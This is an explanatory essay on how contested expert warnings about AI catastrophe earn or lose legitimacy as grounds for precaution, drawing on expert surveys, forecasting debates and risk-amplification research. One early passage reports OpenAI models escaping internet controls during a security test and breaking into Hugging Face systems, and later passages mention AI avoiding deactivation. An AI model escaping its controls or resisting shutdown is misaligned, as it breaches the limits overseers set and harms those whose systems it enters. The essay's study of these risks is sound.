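# How Contested Expert Warnings Gain or Lose Legitimacy as Grounds for Precaution

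## What makes an expert warning contested and a precaution legitimate

An expert warning is a statement by people with specialist knowledge that some activity may do serious harm. It is contested when other qualified people reject it or rate the danger very differently. Governments have had to respond to contested warnings about industrial chemicals, genetically modified crops and the climate, and they now face warnings that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe. Nearly everyone who must respond, including most legislators, is an outsider, meaning someone who cannot check the experts' reasoning directly. Legislators must decide whether to restrict an activity before anyone has shown that it does the harm, and other people must then decide whether to accept that decision.

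The US Congress faced contested expert warnings about AI in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026). Four weeks later, the New York City Council held a hearing on a package of AI bills. Coxon told the hearing that loss of control over AI was more likely than not, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three (Gioino, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a figure on the worst case (Stan, *'More likely than not that humanity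 loses control'*, 2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with two researchers now deeply concerned about AI, is not worried about human extinction "at all" (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

These figures describe different events, since losing control of AI need not mean extinction, and a legislator has no obvious way to choose among them. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a senior Democrat on one congressional committee who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually damage a person's credibility. The same lawmaker wanted a special committee on AI because it could "do that work for me". It is slightly odd to hold a firm view of the warning and also want someone else to look into it, but any outsider is in roughly this position, because they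 have to decide before they have learned the field.

Disbelief alone does not make a warning contested in the sense used above. President Trump said that he had no such concerns, but he is an outsider too, and his opinion is evidence of how the warning was received. LeCun's dissent is different because he has the expertise to assess the claim. Experts can also agree on what happened but disagree about what it is evidence of. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at the company Hugging Face. According to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Coxon and Hubinger see such break-ins as early signs of a possible catastrophe, while some security specialists see them as a faster version of a problem they have fought for decades. A fuller account of the break-in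 might not resolve this disagreement.

### Truth, belief and legitimacy

Arguments over warnings like these conflate whether the warning is true, whether outsiders believe it, and whether acting on it is legitimate.

A warning stated as a probability can be correct even if the event never happens. If Hubinger's figure of 10 percent is exactly right, a quiet decade is still 90 percent likely, so it would not refute the figure. One can ask instead whether the evidence available at the time supported an estimate of about that size. Coxon's post also contained two claims that are easy to confuse, one about what people in the AI companies believe and one about what AI may do. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected extinction by 2030 but accepted that Coxon, after about three years inside two of the companies, was well placed to report the thinking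 there. A legislator can check the first claim by asking other employees, but their answers would not establish the second.

A warning is credible when people believe it is technically sound. A true warning can have too little credibility to persuade anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses asbestos as its example. Regulators often disregarded possible harms because nobody had scientific proof of a causal connection, and by the time researchers had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

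Public belief in a warning does not make a precaution legitimate either. Suppose a pesticide residue is harmful and everyone accepts this, but a government bans only imported fruit that carries it and leaves home-grown fruit with the same residue on sale. The ban mainly protects local growers. To prevent this sort of abuse, governments agreed in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) that environmental trade measures should not be a "disguised restriction on international trade".

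It is easier to see what an objection targets if we separate whether a warning is true, whether its source can be trusted, and who should make the rules. When LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", he gave outsiders a possible reason to trust them less, but an agenda doesn't affect whether AI is dangerous. The objections to that month's Senate talks on AI legislation concerned who would write and enforce the rules. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. Someone can fully accept the warning and still make that complaint.

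Legitimacy has two senses. A decision has perceived legitimacy if people accept it as rightly made, and normative legitimacy if it deserves that acceptance. Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy, but establishing normative legitimacy requires an argument about standards. A decision can have either kind without the other. An agency that conceals awkward data may have wide acceptance until somebody leaks the data, and people may reject a scrupulous agency's decision without ever having learned how the agency reached it.

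Arguments about whether a precaution is legitimate can draw on published standards. The United Nations declaration calls for public access to environmental information that authorities hold, participation in decisions, and effective access to redress. The Wingspread statement, which scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up at a 1998 meeting, went further and required precautionary decisions to be "open, informed and democratic" and to include the people they might affect. Ekman, in *Precautionary principle*, points out that this conflicts with a common view that elected officials should make important public decisions. So two people could agree on every fact about how a council voted and still disagree about whether the vote deserved acceptance.

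### What scientific advice needs before anyone uses it

The most widely used account of why decision makers take up some expert advice and ignore the rest comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*. They drew on cases in US water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries, and concluded that advice needs three attributes:

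- *Salience* is relevance to the choice a decision maker actually faces. A farmer needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much of it to expect.
- *Credibility* is whether the audience thinks the information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy.
- *Legitimacy* is whether the audience sees the process that produced the information as unbiased and fair, with due regard for the values and concerns of the different parties.

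They explain why advice needs each attribute by building up a simple case. At first, one scientist advises one official. The scientist may answer a question the official never had, so the two must talk, or the advice will lack salience. If a second scientist contradicts the first and both are equally relevant, the official will tend to follow whichever seems more believable, so credibility starts to matter. When more officials with different interests are involved, they will want to know who framed the problem, whose concerns counted and which options nobody looked at. Some may refuse advice they find both relevant and believable because they think the process was unfair. A contested AI warning before Congress has all of these complications.

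Cash and colleagues treat salience, credibility and legitimacy as thresholds, so a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. *From regional climate models to usable information* applies the same condition to climate projections, which count as usable only if they are sufficiently salient, credible and legitimate. Two of the examples in Cash and colleagues show how advice can fall short. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that held little interest for the parties to the biodiversity treaty, who largely ignored it. The founders of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body that assesses climate science for governments, put credibility first, with peer review and careful vetting of participants. Participants from developing countries then began to question how few of their scientists and perspectives it included.

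Improving one attribute can damage another. Letting officials help set the questions makes the answers more relevant but can also make the science look political. Excluding officials and sceptics protects the appearance of rigour, but they may then call the process unfair. The organisers of the US National Assessment of climate change partly addressed this by first gathering regional groups to help set the agenda and leaving the more selective expert analysis for later.

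The framework suggests that credibility was only part of the difficulty with the warnings of September 2026. Even if committee members fully believed an estimate of the probability of extinction, they could not tell from it which of the measures before them would lower that probability. Salience also depends on timing, and Solender reported that the House had just four more days in session before the election.

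The framework explains only whether people use information, so even a false warning could pass all three thresholds. It also covers only the perceived legitimacy of the process that produces advice. A decision based on that advice needs its own legitimacy, since even a fair panel could supply the evidence for the fruit ban described above.

The evidence also comes from fields where users can see results. Cash and colleagues observe that people who cannot evaluate information judge it "by proxy", looking at the process, the participants and the organisations behind it, and that credibility shifts over time as users learn whether the scientists were right. A farmer can check a seasonal forecast against the weather that follows, but experts cannot build that kind of track record on human extinction, only on smaller predictions along the way. The other proxies probably matter more in that case,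 but none of the four groups of cases tests this.

### What counts as a precaution

A precautionary decision restricts, delays or adds safeguards to an activity before anyone has established that it does harm. In Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, the best-known statement of the idea, governments agreed not to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage merely because the science is not fully certain. The principle leaves open how likely the harm must be and how much a government should give up to avoid it, and the many versions of the precautionary principle differ mainly on those points.

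Most versions of the precautionary principle share three elements, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy: uncertainty, harm and action. A measure that involves no uncertainty is ordinary prevention, like a speed limit, and a response that involves no action is an inquiry. These distinctions make it fairly easy to classify the proposals that Solender listed after Coxon's post. Representative Ted Lieu's bill, which would require developers to build in a "kill switch" that a human can activate, is a safeguard. The legislation that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised would delay one activity, by pausing advanced AI, and prohibit another, by banning superintelligence. The proposed select committee might be useful, but it is not a precaution because it would restrict nothing.

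The Rio wording fits contested warnings a little loosely, partly because it is about the environment and partly because a lack of full certainty describes nearly every scientific question, including those on which almost all experts agree. The disagreement over AI goes further, since some qualified people think the warning is simply wrong. The European Union's legal definition, which Ekman quotes, fits better. Under it, a policy or action that might cause harm should not go ahead if there is "still no scientific agreement on the issue", though the decision can be reviewed when more scientific information becomes available. People who doubt the warning can accept a restriction more easily if they know what evidence would lead to its removal.

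### Whether an outsider can read the decision

Outsiders cannot check the science, but they can check whether a decision is legible. A decision passes this working test if an outsider can say:

1. what was decided;
2. who decided it;
3. on what evidence;
4. under what rule;
5. what would reverse it.

If the New York City Council had passed one of its bills straight after the October hearing, anyone could have named the measure and the 51 members responsible for it. The evidence would have been harder to state. The council could have pointed to the testimony, but it might have been acting on Coxon's estimate, on Turner's lower one, or on the companies' inability to give any. A rule for when a risk justifies a restriction would have been harder still to state. The council would have had to decide whether one chance in a hundred is enough if one in three is, and whether the answer depends on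 what the restriction costs. It would also have needed a condition for lifting the restriction. Gioino reported testimony by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the field's ability even to notice misaligned AI is poor and getting worse. A council that believed this could not sensibly promise to lift the restriction once the companies stopped finding problems. It would have to name some other condition, such as a test that outside experts accept.

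Legibility is a weaker property than legitimacy. The fruit ban could be perfectly legible, with its favouritism written into the text, and a hurried, badly explained restriction could turn out to be the right one. Naming the evidence also doesn't enable an outsider to evaluate it. But legibility gives people something definite to accept or dispute. People who think the rule is too strict can attack it without showing that the experts are dishonest, and people who accepted the decision for stated reasons can tell when those reasons no longer hold. Without legibility, they have little to go on except whether they trust the people in charge.

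The decision to take a precaution comes late in a longer process. Experts first form an estimate, often by judgement, because nobody has data on comparable cases. Journalists, agencies and campaigners alter the estimate as they pass it on, which strengthens or weakens the public response. Outsiders then judge the people behind the estimate and the people disputing it, some of whom may have money at stake. Officials need a rule for acting on evidence that experts still dispute. They may ask a panel to report where those experts agree, and somebody has to decide which question the panel answers and who else gets a say. Then a legislature or a company acts, and people judge the action by what follows. That last judgement may be the hardest to make well, because if no catastrophe comes, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the precaution worked or the warning was wrong.

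## What AI experts disagree about

People who warn the public are not a random sample of their field, so a legislator who has heard Coxon and Turner would reasonably want to know how many of their colleagues agree. Surveys give a rough answer, but the results depend a lot on who replied and exactly what the researchers asked, so the headline percentages are easy to misread.

### What the surveys measured

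The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Grace and colleagues questioned people who had published machine-learning papers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40 percent of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. That result is now mostly outdated because the respondents answered before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, and Field warns that a few years can invalidate such surveys.

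Field emailed 1,090 people to find out why experts disagree, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About one in ten replied (111 people), and most of the safety researchers among them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and 77 percent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the paper's abstract gives 78). But 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone may well think the danger is exaggerated and still want the people building AI to worry about it. A legislator can therefore learn little from the 77 percent figure about how large experts think the danger is.

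Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. (The abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match the results.) People who knew the idea better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation is weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature.

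In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds, and between rounds they see each other's anonymous answers and reasons so that they can reconsider their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They recruited through a database, professional networks, colleagues' nominations and a public self-nomination form, and required relevant experience or publications. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risks, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities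 such as deception and weapons development. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute questions every month. The panel, LEAP, is broader than the Delphi group. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. The Institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate for the period to 2100 as 2 percent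 if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

An older set of estimates comes from the Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

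| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Delphi panel, 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress), 1% (rapid), medians |
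| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid), medians |

The Delphi and LEAP estimates for 2030 differ by a factor of at least twenty, but much of the gap comes from asking about different events. The Delphi panel would count a very expensive cyberattack as a catastrophe, while the LEAP question requires roughly 800 million deaths. A newspaper could truthfully report either figure as the experts' estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

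The wording of a question also affects whether experts look more or less worried than the public. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, found that US voters rated 18 AI risks as more likely and more harmful than machine-learning researchers did, although only 120 of the 8,000 researchers they emailed took part. The LEAP panel gave the opposite result when the Institute asked about the chance of a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts and 35 percent among the public.

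### How a typical answer can hide a split

Saeri and colleagues report that the median ratings of expected harm in the Delphi study clustered around "substantial", the middle of the scale, but that the same experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Both findings can hold because expected harm is an average over possible outcomes. Suppose one expert is certain that a risk will do substantial harm, which is level 3 of 5. Another gives level 3 a 50 percent chance, and gives negligible harm (level 1) and catastrophe (level 5) 25 percent each. The second expert's expected harm is also 3 (0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 5), even though only that expert thinks catastrophe is possible.

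Asking directly about catastrophe helps, but a single summary figure can still mislead. If six experts say 1 percent and five say 40 percent, the median is 1 percent. If one of the six switches to 40 percent, the median jumps to 40. The mean of the original answers is about 19 percent, which is far from what any of the experts said. The tournament's forecasts also varied widely. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, and a council that heard only the median of 3 percent might think the experts roughly agreed.

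Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about risks with no historical frequency to go by, such as AI that pursues unintended goals, than about familiar ones like cybercrime. Another round of discussion might not have changed this. Saeri and colleagues write that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements, and official assessment panels also have difficulty resolving them.

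### Where the disagreement lies

Field suspects that sceptics doubt the danger because they have not encountered the arguments. If so, encountering them should change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried something close to this in April and May 2023, in what it called an adversarial collaboration, where opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the results. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and the groups learned to summarise each other's arguments well.

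The two groups converged very little. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. It is not clear that the debate caused even that drop, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public. Twenty-two people chosen because they disagree cannot represent a whole field, but their disagreement clearly didn't come from ignorance of the arguments. Ignorance may explain more of the disagreement among Field's respondents, few of whom had spent 80 hours on the question.

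The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether an outside evaluator would conclude that AI systems had dangerous abilities to act on their own, such as avoiding deactivation. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups. The rest of the disagreement concerned later events, including how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, and how well society would respond. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and counted severe harms short of extinction, the median estimates were much closer, at 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group.

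Public arguments about extinction seem to divide in a similar way. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the premises from what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models classified each premise as a present fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value, then compared optimistic with pessimistic arguments to find where they conflicted. On existential risk, causal claims made up 40 percent of the underlying conflicts and forecasts 26 percent. Present facts accounted for 19 percent and values for 11 percent, in both cases less than their share of the premises. One comparison paired LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will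 improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

An analysis of podcast transcripts could miss some conflicts over values, because the host chooses the guests and speakers often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method also infers unstated premises, and that the adversarial collaboration reached the same conclusion when opponents had weeks to make their values explicit. But both projects concern the size of the risk, and values probably matter more in deciding how much to give up to reduce it. Even on that question, the two sides may be closer than one would guess from their risk estimates, since some of the sceptics in the collaboration regarded a 1 percent risk as high. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that most of humanity dies.

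Many of the causal claims depend on what sort of thing AI is, which experts disagree about. Field's respondents fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Koçak and colleagues describe the podcast debate in nearly the same terms, with optimists stressing that people design AI and pessimists stressing that its abilities emerge in ways nobody foresees. Critics of the warnings think the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent gets too little scrutiny. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many compared machines with humans or tied the loss of control to consciousness without defending the connection. This is a fair complaint about those papers, but it does not apply to every argument for concern. Yampolskiy argued on the podcast that permanent safety would require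 immensely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more, and that argument does not depend on the software being conscious.

### Whether the probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. Their reason is partly political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and "forecasters say 10 percent" is a justification only if someone can explain where the number came from. Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster might explain it.

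An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no clear reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither is much help in judging whether humans would lose control of a machine more intelligent than they are. A tested theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relationship between size and frequency. There is no comparable model of technological progress and how governments will respond to it.

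That leaves the forecaster's track record, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is of little use for very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same except that she never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. They calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95 percent confident that the better forecaster would have the better score. They would need fewer forecasts if both answered the same questions, which they do not in this example, but still far more than any person could make.

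Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that numerical forecasts about AI progress show over time who tends to be right, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and other qualitative methods. This seems correct for near-term questions, but it is less clear that it helps with extinction. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well on them, so this record gives an outsider no reason to prefer either group's median estimate of extinction risk, even though the two estimates differ eightfold.

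A stronger reply is that if forecasts are too unreliable to justify an estimate of 10 percent, they are also too unreliable to justify one near zero, and a government that does nothing is acting as though the risk were small. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the burden of justification falls on whoever wants to restrict other people, because a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. But that is a principle about government, and someone could accept everything they say about forecasting and still reject it. Applied strictly, it would rule out most precautions that rest on contested science. Rejecting it leaves open what rule governments should follow when estimates differ.

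Experts can also tell policymakers useful things without giving an exact probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence and that experts often give their best guesses, but recommends other ways to express their uncertainty. Comparisons may be more robust than absolute figures. In the 2026 LEAP survey, both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. A legislator could use that judgement without accepting either the 2 percent or the 10 percent figure.

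### What the progress of 2025 and 2026 changed

Forecasts of AI's impact have risen. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows the experts' average rising from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. Most participants changed their forecasts little, but 11 percent lowered theirs by more than a full level.

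People who already expected very fast progress had less to revise. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, forecasts when AI will take over programming from human engineers. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported that its expected dates had moved only slightly earlier.

Mathematics produced the clearest surprise. In August and September 2025, the LEAP experts gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 20 percent chance by 2030. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for these seven problems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the maintainers of the proof-checking language Lean, confirmed the proof. One outcome can't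 refute a 10 percent estimate, so the reasons LEAP recorded are more informative. Some forecasters gave low estimates because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years, which the proof does not affect. Others were wrong to think that current AI could not do such creative mathematics.

The effect of this on estimates of catastrophe is less clear. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk when they assumed that AI with roughly human-level general abilities would arrive by 2070. By 2026, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel gave such AI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, and expected it around 2047 if it came at all. The definitions differ somewhat, but a forecaster who reasoned as the 2022 group did should now be more worried. A sceptic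 who doubts that AI would escape human control has less reason to change their estimate, because the proof is evidence of what AI can do and doesn't settle whether its makers can control it.

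## How warnings are amplified or weakened on the way to the public

Most people hear experts' estimates of AI risk secondhand, from journalists, politicians or friends who choose what to pass on, so the public response can change far more than the evidence does. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team with a post warning that "the world is in peril", which drew roughly a million views. When Coxon left the same company seven months later, the announcement drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that several people in more senior positions had already said much the same thing.

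### From a risk event to its ripples

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) is the best-known account of how warnings are amplified or weakened. It seeks to explain why some risks that technical experts rate as minor provoke enormous public reactions, while some well-documented dangers provoke hardly any. Social amplification refers to the processes that strengthen the response of the public and its institutions to a risk, and social attenuation is the weakening of that response.

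The process begins with a risk event, which can be an accident, the discovery of pollution or a report that reveals something about a danger. A few people experience the event directly. Everyone else learns of it through amplification stations, the people and groups that receive information about a risk, alter it and pass it on. Scientists, regulators, newspapers, campaign groups and circles of friends can all be stations.

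Stations cannot pass on everything they receive, so they filter it and recode what remains into a new message for their own audience. Kasperson and colleagues divide a message into facts, inferences, value judgements and symbols, any of which can change on the way. Suppose the US Environmental Protection Agency measures how much of a pollutant a factory emits each day. One newspaper infers that the emissions threaten people's health, another adds that they exceed the legal limit, and a campaign group calls the factory "big business", which casts it as a villain without changing the measurement. Kasperson and colleagues suspect that adding or removing symbols is the most powerful way to change a message.

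Experts filter warnings too, before anyone else passes them on. In 1984 the EPA assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. Americans were worried about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure. It knew that leaded petrol also released a significant amount of the chemical into the air, but from the start the public heard about the food and water and not about the air.

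Four attributes of the information about a danger affect how strongly people respond. Heavy coverage can raise concern whether or not it is accurate, because repetition keeps attention on the danger and reminds people of earlier failures. Balanced coverage may not help much, since reassurance does not reliably cancel out alarm. When experts disagree, people doubt that anyone understands the hazard, and those who already fear it will probably fear it more. Dramatic reports make a danger easier to imagine, as when reports during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant warned that a hydrogen bubble could blow the top off the reactor within two days. People also respond to the connotations of individual words, and may fight a "dump" when they would tolerate a "waste disposal facility".

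Kasperson and colleagues propose four mechanisms that shape how people then interpret what they have heard. Individuals rely on heuristics (mental shortcuts) and their own values to decide which risks deserve attention. Political and social groups add a risk to their agenda, and their members may then hold to the group's view even when new information conflicts with it. People stigmatize and avoid places and technologies they associate with contamination. An event also has signal value, which is what it suggests about a danger and the people managing it, beyond the harm it did.

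The group mechanism is meant to explain responses to risk that individual psychology does not. Researchers already knew that people worry more about risks that are unfamiliar, involuntary or potentially catastrophic. But Renn, Burns and colleagues (1992), in a later article also called *The social amplification of risk*, argue that these findings do not explain why people attend to some features of a risk and ignore others, or why different societies interpret the same risk differently.

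Signal value explains why the death toll is a poor guide to the reaction. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because everyone understands trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people take it to mean that worse is coming. Kasperson and colleagues give five examples of events with potentially high signal value:

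| Event | What people may take it to mean |
|---|---|
| A report that industrial chemicals are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared |
| Regulators or company officials resign "in conscience" | The managers are hiding the risks and cannot be trusted |
| News that waste has spread beyond a hazardous waste site | The managers are not in control |
| Scientists dispute whether a study of disease is valid | The experts do not understand the hazard |
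| Regulators describe a contaminant in drinking water as a very low risk compared with others | The managers do not care about the people who will be harmed, and do not understand long-term effects |

None of these interpretations follows from the event. An official can resign over a disagreement that was never secret, and scientists can argue about one study while agreeing that the hazard is real. The table is also a list of illustrations, so it does not show how often people draw these conclusions. Its emphasis on managers does have some support. In its review of later research, *Managing the social amplification of risk* (Busby and Onggo, 2012) cites work showing that misconduct by organisations is typically the largest influence on amplification.

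The response to a risk has consequences of its own, which Kasperson and colleagues compare to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, then fell by more than a quarter. The Three Mile Island accident probably killed nobody, but it led to stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power around the world. Operators elsewhere also shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest parts of running a reactor. A precaution can therefore be one of these consequences, and it can add to the physical danger.

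### Dangers that attract too little attention

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. Kasperson and colleagues list it among significant, well-documented hazards that the public largely ignores, along with smoking and driving without a seat belt. Taking radon through the same steps shows why. The gas has no smell, and no single event makes its presence in a basement news. No company put it there, nobody has resigned over it, and newspapers have nothing to photograph.

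Some attenuation is unavoidable, since people could not get through the day if they responded to every risk they heard about. It does damage when it delays a response that people would have wanted, as in the US opioid crisis. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) summarises a study by Cantor and colleagues, which found that the signs of danger grew before 2011 while the public response stayed muted, and that this allowed the problem to become a national emergency. After 2011, media attention increased and people began looking for someone to hold accountable. Cantor and colleagues also found that the framework gives too little weight to economic incentives, which is a serious gap when a company profits from the hazard.

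A warning can also fail because something else is in the news. In *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) searched American news from 2000 to 2021 for general risk vocabulary and collected 271,854 articles. They identified 14 signal events that stood out from ordinary risk coverage. Two of these, the "War on Terror" and COVID-19, spread across several categories of news, and coverage of COVID-19 reduced the coverage of other risks. Earlier studies usually searched for a single subject, such as Zika or swine flu, so they could not have detected this effect. The findings suggest that a warning's reach depends partly on when it is given, although article counts don't measure what readers feared.

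### What happens to public opinion

To test the framework properly, researchers need to measure opinion before a scare begins, but they rarely know when one is coming. *The media and genetically modified foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) used survey data from before, during and after a surge in British reporting on genetically modified food in spring 1999. People's perception of the food's risk rose and fell with the amount of coverage, as the framework would predict. But their opinion of its benefits fell and apparently did not recover, and their trust in its regulators did not change.

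A contested expert warning was behind the coverage. According to a UK Parliament report, the debate peaked in mid-February, after 22 scientists wrote to the *Guardian* in support of Arpad Pusztai's unpublished work on rats fed modified potatoes. The story stayed on the front pages for seven to ten days. The report's researchers doubted that the letter was the only cause, but a public dispute among scientists is one of the events in the 1988 table.

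Frewer and colleagues' results only partly support the framework. The rise and fall in perceived risk fits it well. The lasting drop in perceived benefits is less expected, and it matters for policy because someone who no longer fears a technology may still see no reason to allow it. Trust in regulators stayed steady, so people can evidently become alarmed about a hazard without concluding that its managers are dishonest. This is a reason not to read the 1988 table too literally.

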